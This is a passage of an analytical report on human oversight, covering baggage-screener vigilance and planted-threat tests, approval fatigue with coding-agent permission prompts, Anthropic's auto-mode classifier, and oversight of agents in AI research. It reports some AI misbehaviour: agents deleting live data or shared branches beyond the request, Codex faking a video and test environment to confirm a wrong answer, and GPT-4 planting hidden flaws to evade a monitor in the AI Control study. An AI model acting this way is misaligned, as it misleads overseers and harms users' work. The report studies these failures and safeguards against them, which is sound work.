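Attention can also fade during a shift. In the 1940s, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer that moved round a dial in steady steps and to report an occasional double step. Their detection rate fell by about ten percentage points after the first half hour of a two-hour watch, then declined more slowly. European rules limit screeners to 20 minutes of X-ray images at a time. An airport security expert told Buser that this limit was probably based on vigilance studies like Mackworth's. American screeners have had a limit of 30 minutes, but Speed, Silva and colleagues (2015) found its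 origin unclear.

Baggage screening may not follow Mackworth's pattern. A double step lasts only a moment, so a brief lapse in attention is enough to miss it, whereas a screener must judge every image. In a four-month study at a European airport, Buser let 22 screeners work for up to an hour in a room away from the checkpoint. The screeners analysed about 250,000 images in 1,170 sessions. Their detection of planted threats fell over a session only when they worked through images quickly. In Buser's laboratory study, a ten-minute break every 20 minutes made no difference to detection, though screeners without breaks reported more distress.

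The airport study probably overstates how well screeners detect threats late in long sessions. Screeners could stop whenever they felt tired and averaged 35 minutes, so the later data come mainly from sessions in which they felt able to continue. Differences between screeners explained 9.9% of the variation in detection, compared with 1.8% for time on task, pace and the other conditions Buser measured combined.

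### Planted threats

Real threats are rare in baggage screening, so airports add fake ones. Threat image projection (TIP) inserts a stored picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray images of some passengers' bags, typically between 1% and 4% of them. If the screener stops the bag, the software reveals that the threat was fake. TIP makes threats seem more common, and its record of hits and misses is used to measure the screener's detection rate.

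People's ability to find rare targets is difficult to improve. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven methods, including forcing people to answer more slowly and having them search in pairs. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only inserting bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and this also increased false alarms.

In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026), Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues spread the extra targets throughout the task, as TIP does. Students searched for a T among Ls, and one display in ten contained a T. Mixing 50 planted Ts into 250 ordinary displays helped them find more of the ordinary Ts without causing more false alarms. In the next experiment, students looked for either a T or an O. When every planted target was the same letter, they became better at finding that letter but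 no better at finding the other.

Eye tracking in a third experiment suggested why, showing that the students looked first at items that resembled the letter planted more often but did not inspect more items. A fourth experiment indicated that planting works by making a target seem more common, and that feedback alone does not explain the benefit.

Searching for letters is much simpler than searching luggage, but the result suggests a weakness in TIP. A library of mostly guns would mainly improve the search for guns. It would help less with a new type of bomb, which, like the letter that was never planted, would not appear in the tests.

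TIP is better supported as a way to measure screeners' performance. Buser compared 1.2 million projected threats with 1,194 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the same airport. Screeners who detected more of the projected threats were also more likely to pass the covert tests. Screeners overall stopped about 80% of the real items, a lower rate than for projected ones. One reason may be that some projections are easy to recognise as fakes. Buser cites research that found a third of them unrealistic. Detection of projected threats also rose over the four years, and Buser suggests replacing about a tenth of the library each year so that screeners do not just memorise the images.

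Planting targets may not be the best use of a reviewer's time. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that adding planted targets did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each scan.

### Covert tests in the United States

American covert tests have produced much worse results. In 2006, screeners failed to stop fake bomb materials in 75% of 70 tests at Los Angeles and 60% of 75 tests at Chicago O'Hare, according to Police Magazine (2007). In June 2015, ABC News reported that undercover investigators from the Department of Homeland Security had carried mock explosives or banned weapons through checkpoints in 67 of 70 tests, a failure rate of about 95%. In November 2017, ABC reported on another round of tests and quoted a source who said a failure rate of 80% was "in the ballpark".

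These numbers cover more than X-ray screening. In one of the 2015 tests, officers patted down an investigator and missed a fake bomb taped to his back. The numbers also cannot be compared directly with the 80% detection rate at Buser's airport, because results depend heavily on how well testers hide the items and how much they know about the checkpoint. The details of the American tests are classified, so outsiders cannot tell how hard they were.

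Tests also help only if somebody keeps the results. In 2016, the GAO, which audits the American government for Congress, told the Transportation Security Administration to collect complete data on its assessments of X-ray operators and to track whether it carried out the recommendations that followed covert tests.

### How many planted items are enough

Suppose an airport wants to tell a screener who catches 90% of threats from one who catches 50%. It plants *n* threats and passes anyone who stops at least *k* of them. The chance that a screener with detection rate *d* passes is

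$$\sum_{i=k}^{n}\binom{n}{i}d^{\,i}(1-d)^{n-i}$$

| Planted threats | Pass mark | Chance that the 50% screener passes | Chance that the 90% screener fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 18.8% | 8.1% |
| 10 | 8 | 5.5% | 7.0% |
| 13 | 10 | 4.6% | 3.4% |
| 25 | 19 | 0.7% | 1.0% |

Thirteen is the smallest number of threats that keeps both risks below 5%. The software at Buser's airport projected threats into 2.9% of bags, so a screener there would see 13 of them in about 450 bags. If one bag in 100,000 contained a real threat, it would take 1.3 million bags to get 13 real ones, and the airport would still not know about those the screener had missed.

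Smaller differences take far more tests to detect. Telling 90% from 80% with the same risks requires roughly 130 planted threats, consistent with Buser's advice to use at least 100 before drawing conclusions about a screener. The calculation also assumes that planted threats are as hard to find as real ones. If they are easier, the test will overestimate how well the screener finds real threats, and planting more will make the estimate more precise without correcting that error.

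### Tests for people who oversee AI agents

A person who approves an AI agent's actions has the same problem as a baggage screener, since nearly all proposals are harmless and the harmful ones may be unlike any the reviewer has seen. Approval fatigue makes this worse (section 9 covers it among software developers). Two papers from 2026 propose remedies similar to those used at airports, but neither tests them on people who oversee agents.

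Mitchell and colleagues propose planting errors, and suggest that a reviewer who misses one could be given a break, a different task or retraining. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* also proposes planted errors, along with replaying past cases. Reviewers with plenty of time would first establish the right answers, and the organisation would then see how many of the bad cases its reviewers catch under their normal workload. This would measure how much reviewers miss because they are rushed, but not the errors that even careful reviewers miss.

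The research on screening suggests how to run such tests. The planted errors need to cover many kinds of harm, because a reviewer who sees only planted file deletions may learn to look for deletions and overlook a leaked password. A single miss is weak evidence of poor reviewing, since even a reviewer who catches 90% of planted errors will miss some. The software must also block any planted action that the reviewer approves, because an agent could carry it out, whereas the gun images planted in baggage scans are harmless.

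*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* also proposes capping each reviewer's workload, with separate limits for different risk levels. When the queue exceeded the limit, the organisation would slow the system, pause low-priority agents or add reviewers. Buser's airport study supports having some limit on pace but does not show where to set it. An earlier airport study that Buser cites found that detection fell by two percentage points over sessions of up to 30 minutes, but only among screeners who inspected more than 5.4 images a minute, a figure that simply divided the faster half of the sessions from the slower half. Checking an agent's plan takes longer than checking a bag, so an organisation would have to find its own limit, perhaps by testing reviewers with planted errors at different workloads.

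Both papers recommend tracking how long reviewers take and how often they refuse. Mitchell and colleagues would also track whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes rise. They warn that this monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may change their behaviour to suit the measure. These measures can also mislead. Buser's airport screeners became faster and stopped fewer bags as their sessions went on, whatever their pace, but their detection rate fell only when the pace was high. A manager who saw only review times and refusals would have suspected a problem in many sessions where detection had not fallen.

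### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

Mitchell and colleagues also suggest having reviewers record their own judgement before they see the machine's. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this by giving 199 people online a nutrition task with advice from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some had to decide before seeing the advice, while others had to wait for it or ask for it. As a group, these three designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explaining the advice did, but people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped them most.

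The best evidence on this remedy comes from *Who Goes First?* (2022), in which Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues asked 19 veterinary radiologists to read X-rays with the help of an AI tool. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's took no longer overall, and they agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. Answering first may therefore have raised their threshold for agreeing without making them better at telling the AI's errors from its correct answers. They were also less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion when they disagreed with the AI.

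## Permission prompts in coding agents

A coding agent is an AI agent that works on software. Asked to fix a login page, it searches the project's files, edits the code, runs the tests and tries again if they fail. It does much of this through the command line, where one line of text can rename a file or erase a database. Many agents therefore show a permission prompt before some actions, so that the user can allow or refuse them. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys by the programmers' website Stack Overflow in which the share of developers using agents rose from 31% in 2025 to 59% in a smaller survey in April 2026. Like airport screeners, these developers have to spot rare dangers, but they are also trying to get their own work done.

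### What a prompt shows

Products differ in how much information their prompts give the user. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes prompts that ask "Allow this action?" with no context, so the user has to guess. Anthropic's Claude Code shows every changed line when it proposes to edit a file. For a shell command, the user generally sees the command's text, which may not make clear what the command will do.

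*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzes 290 reports of trouble with agents. It gives the example of a command that runs a project's setup script. The command looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run. Problems with user review contributed to the trouble in 105 of the reports. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (a few involved both).

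In an example from *Shall We Approve?* (2026), an agent proposes the same command to delete old build files and recompile in two projects. The command calls a tool that is harmful in one project and harmless in the other. Someone who reads only the command has to treat both cases alike, however attentive they are. The Patriot crew in section 4 had the same problem with a jet that looked like a missile on the screen.

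Many users don't read permission requests closely. *Let the Agent Do It?* reports a survey of 107 software practitioners about permissions, in which 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". This decline in a reviewer's attention as requests accumulate is called approval fatigue.

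### How standing permissions grow

Users can end the interruptions by clicking "don't ask again" or by writing a rule that allows a type of command in advance. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written such a rule for shell commands, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic counts 5% who allow any shell command and another 43% who allow an interpreter such as Python. (It is unclear whether these are shares of all users or only of those with a rule.)

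A rule that allows Python is broader than it sounds, because the agent can write any program in Python and then run it under that rule. Anthropic considers such rules practically equivalent to allowing everything. At some point, 62% of users had turned prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with prompts off.

These choices widen the agent's nominal autonomy, often by more than the user intended. Someone who only wanted to stop prompts about a test script may, months later, still be allowing far more than that, with no prompt to remind them. A user who keeps every prompt but approves them all gives the agent about the same effective autonomy and spends more time doing it.

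### How automated review became the default

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined millions of interactions with the company's models. Claude Code usually worked for about 45 seconds before it stopped, but the longest 0.1% of these work periods grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Among actions by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models, 73% appeared to involve a person in some way and 0.8% appeared irreversible. Claude classified these actions and tended to overestimate human involvement. Anthropic argued against laws that require approval of every action, which it said would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits".

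The following month, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. It introduced an alternative in which software reviews the agent's actions:

1. Actions that only read or search go ahead. So do edits inside the project folder, which the user can review later.
2. A classifier, which is itself a language model, checks most other actions, including shell commands. It receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but none of the agent's explanations, so a persuasive excuse cannot influence it.
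3. A fast first stage answers only yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, a second stage reasons about the case before deciding.
4. After a block, the agent looks for a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user gets the decision.

Auto mode also sets aside the user's broadest standing rules, such as the one for Python, because they would let commands skip the classifier.

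The second stage reduces unnecessary interruptions but also makes the system less safe. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, the first stage alone had a false-stop rate of 8.5%, and adding the second stage reduced this to 0.4%. But in 52 real cases in which an agent had tried something dangerous, adding the second stage raised the share that got through from 6.6% to 17%.

With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected the cases from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so they exclude dangers that nobody noticed. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as authorised by the user. For example, a request to clean up a proposed code change does not authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history.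 Anthropic conceded that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who checks every action carefully.

Five months later, from 14 August, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans. In October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. By then, users were approving 97% of prompts. An approval rate does not measure how many dangers people catch (see section 1). To measure that, Anthropic needed commands it already knew to be dangerous.

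### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company for a coding study. They worked in a purpose-built environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm, because only the text on the screen had changed. The research company recorded the testers' answers, and Anthropic tested the classifier on the same commands.

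The testers stopped 13.6% of the commands and the classifier stopped 89%. Anthropic also reports that the classifier stopped 800 commands that the testers approved, while the testers stopped six that the classifier allowed.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

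As a second check alongside the classifier, the testers would have raised the number of commands caught only from 937 to 943, or from 89.0% to 89.6%. If the two had made unrelated mistakes, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. They caught six, so the commands that were hard for the classifier were apparently hard for people too.

Early in a session, testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands. After 50 or more prompts, they stopped about 5%, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. Approval fatigue is the obvious explanation, and the rarity of dangerous commands probably contributed. But testers who clicked without reading may have been more likely to reach 50 prompts, so the later figure may include more careless people. Randomizing when each tester saw the dangerous command would help rule this out, but Anthropic doesn't say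 whether it did so.

Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the result could mean that everyone catches about one danger in seven or that one person in seven catches them all. Careful reviewers could lose some protection by giving up their prompts, though the classifier blocked 137 of the 143 commands that testers stopped.

The testers also had nothing of their own at stake. A developer protecting years of work would probably read more closely than someone paid to use a disposable test system. But people who know they are being evaluated tend to take more care. The announcement does not give the testers' false-stop rate, which is the share of harmless prompts they refused. If it was 3%, the overall refusal rate among ordinary users, then their detection rate was about 11 percentage points higher than their false-stop rate, which is only slightly better than chance.

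Anthropic designed the study, built the classifier and sells the product, so it has a commercial interest in the result. It reports that teams and businesses using auto mode complete about 25% more code changes, and it promotes its newer models as able to run unattended for hours. Fewer interruptions should mean more paid use. The choice of commands could also have favoured the classifier, for example if they closely matched the categories it is instructed to block. Only a very large bias could produce a gap of 75 percentage points, so the classifier probably did better than these testers, but by how much is less certain.

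An independent experiment found a much smaller difference. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people without software backgrounds to supervise a simulated agent through 18 everyday actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who were asked to approve each action stopped about 60% of those seven, compared with about 54% for automated review by a model. The tasks were easier to understand than shell commands, and more than a third of the actions deserved a refusal. When requests are few and problems are common, people can therefore do far better than Anthropic's testers did, but a day's programming rarely meets those conditions.

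### Harm in real use

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded how much harm the agent had done in each and how explicitly the user had asked for it. The agent had done serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting records in a live database, in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

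These users had their own work at stake, which removes the main weakness of the experiment. But they chose their own mode, and Anthropic recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to live systems. If users followed that advice, manual sessions offered more chances to do serious damage.

The percentages also depend on how many harmless sessions the safety systems flagged. Suppose 63 sessions in each mode caused serious harm and all of them were flagged. If the systems flagged 1,000 sessions in total with manual approval and 2,625 in auto mode, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the number of harmful sessions was the same. To rule this out, Anthropic would need to report harm as a share of all sessions, or assign users to a mode at random.

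The classifier's miss rate was 17% on the 52 real cases, 11% on the testers' commands and 7% on a set of difficult synthetic cases, after Anthropic had improved the classifier with help from Apollo Research, a safety company. Classifiers can also lack the information they need. In the tests reported in *Shall We Approve?*, automated reviewers that relied on a command's text blocked both dangerous commands and their harmless counterparts. Predicting the command's effects reduced harm but not mistaken blocks, whereas observing the actual effects reduced both. Human and automated reviewers may therefore benefit more from better information about a command's consequences than from reading its text more closely.

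### Why users reject plans more often than commands

Claude Code can also present a plan before it starts work. Users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. Anthropic takes this difference as a sign that people examine plans more closely, which is plausible. A plan describes in ordinary language what the agent would do, so users can compare it with what they wanted, and they see it before any work has started, when changing direction is easy. They see each command mid-task, among dozens or hundreds of others, and its purpose may be unclear.

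But many rejected plans are probably just bad plans. Users can reject a plan because they want the task done differently, whereas they more often reject a command to stop the action altogether. In Wu and colleagues' survey of 203 developers, 65% said they intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and 54% because its approach was wrong or too complicated. Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. If faulty plans are far more common than dangerous commands, users will reject plans more often even if they review both with equal attention.

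Users who review only a plan also miss the details, where much of the danger lies. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asked Claude to "clean up old branches", meaning old versions of a project's code. The agent tried to delete the copies on a shared server, although the user may have meant only those on their own machine. A plan to "remove unused branches" would have looked fine, but the user could not have told from it which copies the agent would delete.

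For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, most of them at one large technology company. They found that the developers oversaw an agent in four ways: planning with it, setting limits in advance, watching it work and reviewing the result. According to Mitchell and colleagues, such developers tend to treat a plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent will do. This is risky unless something checks that the later actions match the plan. In some products, such as the coding agent Devin, the user approves the plan instead of each step. That gives the user a better chance to correct the agent's aim, but leaves its individual actions to other safeguards.

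### Whether experienced users supervise better

Anthropic's February study found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, this had risen to more than 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each action (being "in the loop") to monitoring the work and stepping in when necessary (being "on the loop").

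Replacing approvals with interruptions would be better supervision if the interruptions caught what the approvals used to catch. But beginners who approve each action can stop the agent by refusing, so they have less need to interrupt. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they take on harder tasks, which need more guidance. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out that experienced users do not intervene much more often than beginners. Even at the higher rate, 91% of turns run without interruption.

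The reasons users interrupt Claude matter more than how often they do it. The most common reason, at 32%, was to give Claude missing technical information or correct it. In another 17% of cases, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Anthropic's list of common reasons does not include preventing a dangerous action. A person watching the agent may also have very little time to intervene, because a command that deletes files can finish before they have read it.

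Wu and colleagues tested whether developers who give agents more freedom compensate by being more careful elsewhere, and found no sign that they do. Developers who allowed more autonomy tended to approve actions without close review more often, and they were no more likely to use other safeguards. Among respondents who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Only 20% of all respondents kept or checked a log of what the agent had done.

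Developers who knew about the risks did not review actions more closely. Of those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. These figures are self-reported, and quick approval can be sensible for a familiar command. Developers who inspected the exact changes to the code were less likely to approve several risky types of action without close review, perhaps because they had something concrete to look at.

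More checking does not guarantee better detection of defects. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied 36 people overseeing agents. The participants ran tests and looked at the results, but their checks never turned up the evidence they needed to spot a hidden defect. Their confidence stayed about the same across tasks, although their success at finding defects varied widely.

Experienced users therefore probably get better at keeping an agent on the right task. There is much less reason to think they get better at stopping a harmful command, and the wider permissions they grant it give them fewer chances to do so.

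### When asking more often lets more danger through

If attention declines with every prompt, a system that asks about everything may be less safe than one that asks selectively. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, explores this in a simulation. A guard program gives each action a risk score and sends the riskier ones to a reviewer. The reviewer's reliability on request number *ℓ* is

$$r(\ell)=\max\bigl(0.2,\;1-0.02\,\max(0,\ell-C)\bigr)$$

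where *C* is the reviewer's capacity. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches every danger in the first 25 requests. Reliability then falls by two percentage points per request, reaching 50% at the fiftieth and a floor of 20% at the sixty-fifth.

Turan applied this to 125 actions, most of them chosen to be hard to judge. With a capacity of 25, sending every action to the reviewer let 57% of the dangerous ones through. The best policy sent 64% of the actions and let 42% of the dangerous ones through. With a capacity of 50, sending everything let 39% through, compared with 22% for the best policy.

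A simpler example shows where the benefit comes from. An agent proposes 100 actions, every tenth action is dangerous, and the reviewer has a capacity of 25.

| What the guard sends to the reviewer | Requests | Dangerous actions stopped, of 10 | Dangerous actions let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 100 | 5.2 | 4.8 |
| 25 actions, including nine dangerous ones | 25 | 9 | 1 |
| 25 actions chosen at random | 25 | 2.5 | 7.5 |

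Sending fewer prompts helps only if the guard is good at selecting which actions to send for review. In this example, the guard does better than sending everything only if its 25 requests include more than half of the dangerous actions. Turning off three-quarters of the prompts at random would make things worse.

Turan assumed the shape of the decline rather than measuring it in people. Turan also assumed that a fresh reviewer is perfect, whereas Anthropic's testers stopped only about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session. A reviewer like them would refuse only one or two of the selective guard's nine dangerous requests. But a reviewer who finds that nine requests in 25 are dangerous might soon become more careful, as the people in Yan's experiment may have done. It is also not always clear which actions count as dangerous. When Turan had a language model play three reviewers with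 different attitudes to risk, the pragmatic one called 87 of the 125 actions safe and the cautious one only 45.

### Whether using agents erodes the skill to oversee them

Reviewers can lose the skills they need to oversee an agent, and unlike tiredness, this loss can't be reversed by a night's rest. Mitchell and colleagues argue that it is inherent in working with agents, writing that "oversight degrades the overseer". A good reviewer needs to understand the work and practise judging it. People maintain that ability largely by doing the work themselves, but with an agent they hand that work over. New programmers may never develop the ability, and even experts are at risk when they use an agent just outside their own field, for example to write in an unfamiliar programming language.

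This worry is reasonable given how much developers use these tools. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users average 20 hours a week with the tool. In a survey by Wu and colleagues, half of the developers agreed that they sometimes approved code they did not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long.

The evidence for a lasting loss of skill is weaker. Mitchell and colleagues draw on research into other kinds of automation, programmers' accounts of their own difficulties, and an early study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. None of this compares how many harmful actions the same reviewers catch before and after a year of using agents. The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment happened within single sessions, so it is evidence of fatigue at most.

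Mitchell and colleagues answer several objections. One is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns something for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise while keeping track of a long and fast-changing plan. This shows that the new task is harder, but not that people can't learn it. Another objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. They reply that explanations can themselves mislead, and that no screen design makes up for an exhausting shift. A third is that better-trained AI will make oversight unnecessary. They reply that agents flexible enough to serve people with conflicting needs will always fail some of the time.

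Their remedies include regular work without AI, rotating people between tasks and assigning reviews to people who don't benefit from an approval. All of these use some of the time that agents are supposed to save, so a company that measures only output will be tempted to skip them.

### Whether a machine reviewer restores human control

If Anthropic's figures are even roughly right, an average user is safer with the classifier than with prompts. That is a good reason to use it, but safety is not the same as human control. Auto mode increases the agent's nominal autonomy because most actions go ahead without a person's decision. The agent's effective autonomy may hardly change for users who were already approving almost everything, since they seldom used the veto they lose.

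People could still control the agent through the classifier's rules. Users can specify which servers to trust, which actions to block and which exceptions to allow. This resembles the kind of control that Wood defends (section 3), which people set in advance, and the classifier is also meant to determine what the user has authorised. But the classifier comes with more than 20 default block rules, and users can start without writing any of their own. If a user never looks at the rules, they reflect Anthropic's judgement about which risks matter.

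People don't always use such a power when they have it, either. One group in Yan's experiment set rules in advance for four kinds of consequence, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which sent the decisions back to themselves. They stopped only about 40% of the unauthorised actions, fewer than people who had set no rules did. They had personally approved 133 of the 148 that went through.

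Auto mode may give people more control in the cases it sends back to them. A user who is prompted only after repeated blocks sees few prompts, and those are much more likely to matter. But that user also has less recent practice and must work out what the agent has been doing, as Bainbridge described for operators of automated plants. Anthropic's announcement gives no detection rate for these prompts.

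## AI agents in AI research, and the argument that AI could cause a catastrophe

Some researchers argue that advanced AI could kill everyone, or permanently take away people's influence over the future. A common version of the argument has three steps:

1. Companies build AI systems capable of doing damage on that scale.
2. At least one of these systems pursues an aim that would be disastrous for people.
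3. Nobody stops it before the damage becomes permanent.

A common reply to the argument's third step is that people approve what AI does, so someone would refuse a disastrous proposal. The companies that build AI are a good place to test this reply because agents now do much of their research. Mistakes also matter more there, since a flaw that reviewers miss in one model's work could affect the next model.

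### What the argument needs

The second step doesn't require an AI to hate people. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that more computing power or continued operation could help a system complete almost any task, so it might seek them without valuing them for their own sake. The paper adds that this depends on the system and its constraints, and that not every capable AI must seek power.

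They also insist that each step needs its own evidence. Even an unprecedented disaster would not necessarily kill everyone, because people live in many places and some could adapt. An argument that AI could cause human extinction has to explain why efforts to intervene, survive and recover would all fail. People could also permanently lose power without any accident, if they handed over decisions to AI until they had no realistic way to take them back.

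Showing that reviewers approve everything would remove one reason to reject the third step, but it would not show that a catastrophe is likely, because approval is only one of several barriers to catastrophe.

### How much research agents do

In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. A November report with the same main title, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), updated the figures. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) summarises them:

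| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success without help on tasks that take a person 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success without help on tasks that take a person 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Researchers may also have become better at choosing which tasks to delegate, so the models alone may not explain the improvement. Results also varied by type of work, with agents succeeding at 79% of training-run checks but failing at 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that serves models to users (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*).

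By October, agents were running for 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, or about 46 hours. A researcher who spent two hours a day reviewing this work would have just over two and a half minutes for each hour of it, and one who spent a full eight-hour day on it would have about ten. Running time is a crude measure, because an agent may spend an hour waiting for an experiment to finish, but researchers clearly cannot read everything closely.

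Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much of the company's research AI does, how well the company oversees its agents and how it divides its computing power. It uses a scale from Epoch AI, a research group that rated more than sixty kinds of AI research task from 0 to 5 by how far current systems automate them. Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Leading a task means completing most of it from a broad prompt while a person supervises. Claude did none of the measured work with full autonomy. Claude also supplied some of the ratings, so the exact share calls for some caution.

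In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude diagnosed and repaired a broken data pipeline, tested the repair, and then asked an engineer whether to deploy it. How much this approval checkpoint constrains Claude depends on whether the engineer examines the repair or only reads Claude's account of the tests.

### What people review

OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. Its data partly support this. High-level planning was only a tiny share of what agents wrote, and people intervened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the six months before the September report. People were evidently directing the work, but, as with coding agents, steering a task takes different skills from catching something dangerous.

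These decisions could still depend heavily on the agents. Suppose an agent writes a test of a new model, runs it and summarises the result, and a manager reads the summary and decides to continue. The manager made the decision, but if the test contained an error, any other manager would probably have decided the same way. The officers who approved the Minab strike had the same problem with an outdated record.

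Most checks on individual actions at Anthropic are automatic. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the company's figures, describes two layers of checks. One system examines actions before agents carry them out. In August, it blocked over 20,000 of more than a billion agent decisions, or about one in 47,000. A second system examines finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week. The 50 or so ranked most urgent go to a person.

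The first layer is a checkpoint where software replaces the human reviewer, while the second can reveal a problem only after the agent has acted.

Neither number measures how much harm gets through. If 20 of a week's flagged transcripts contained something serious, people could in principle see all 20, but if 500 did, they would see at most a tenth, however good the ranking. To find out which is closer to the truth, Anthropic could have people read a random sample of the transcripts that nobody escalated. But if a sample of 300 contained no serious cases, there could still plausibly be as many as 1,000 in the full 100,000. Ruling out more than 100 would take a sample of about 3,000.

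According to a summary by Fudan University, by May 2026 Claude was writing over 80% of the code Anthropic added to its internal projects, and engineers were adding about eight times as much code per quarter as in 2024. Unless review time also grew eightfold, each line now gets less of it.

### Why research is hard to check

According to The Rundown AI, people interviewed for OpenAI's November report criticised the agents' research judgement and complained about "AI slop", meaning poor work that machines produce in bulk. An agent's own report can make a failure look like a success, which makes poor work harder to reject.

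The supporting evidence can be false as well. Luu, in *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, describes asking OpenAI's Codex to find the change that had introduced a bug. After several wrong answers, Codex named a plausible change and said it had confirmed this with a test. Luu asked for a video, and Codex produced a convincing one in which the feature worked before the change and failed after it. Luu then tried to reproduce the bug by hand and found that Codex had built an artificial browser environment to fake the failure. Most reviewers would probably have stopped at the video, if not before. (This was in 2025, with an older model, and Luu was pleased enough with the time saved to start using agents much more.)

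Mathematicians can verify a proof line by line or have software do it, but nobody can do the same for a claim that a new training method makes a model safer. OpenAI released a collection of mathematical results from an internal model on 6 October 2026, including computer-checkable versions of many proofs. The next day, according to The Rundown AI, the company withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others.

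AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* points out that most tests of research agents use narrow tasks with easily verified answers, while much of AI research is more open-ended. It concludes from two case studies that agents cannot yet do open-ended work. Reviewers therefore need to be most careful with the work that is hardest to verify.

### Permission, unchecked action and goals

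Discussions of AI risk often conflate three claims about a system: that the rules permit it to act alone (nominal autonomy), that its actions go unchecked in practice (roughly, effective autonomy), and that it has goals of its own. The evidence above mainly concerns effective autonomy, which a system can have without being permitted to act alone or having its own goals.

A system can go unchecked even if it has no permission to act alone. Cigna's software could not refuse a claim without a doctor's signature, but according to former employees, the doctors signed whatever it produced. An unchecked system can also cause harm without having goals. Obsolete code on one of Knight Capital's servers caused the firm's huge trading loss. An AI agent could do similar harm by mistake, for example by corrupting the test that a company uses to decide whether its next model is safe.

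But a system with harmful goals may be unable to act on them. Greenblatt and colleagues tested this in *AI Control* (2023) by telling GPT-4 to slip hidden flaws into computer programs while appearing to do its job. A weaker, trusted model looked for suspicious code, and trusted people could examine a limited number of programs. Several versions of this setup caught most of the sabotage while keeping much of GPT-4's useful work. This shows that checks can work even when a system is trying to defeat them. However, GPT-4 was following instructions and was weaker than today's models, so the experiment provides little evidence about how well the same methods would contain a much more capable system.

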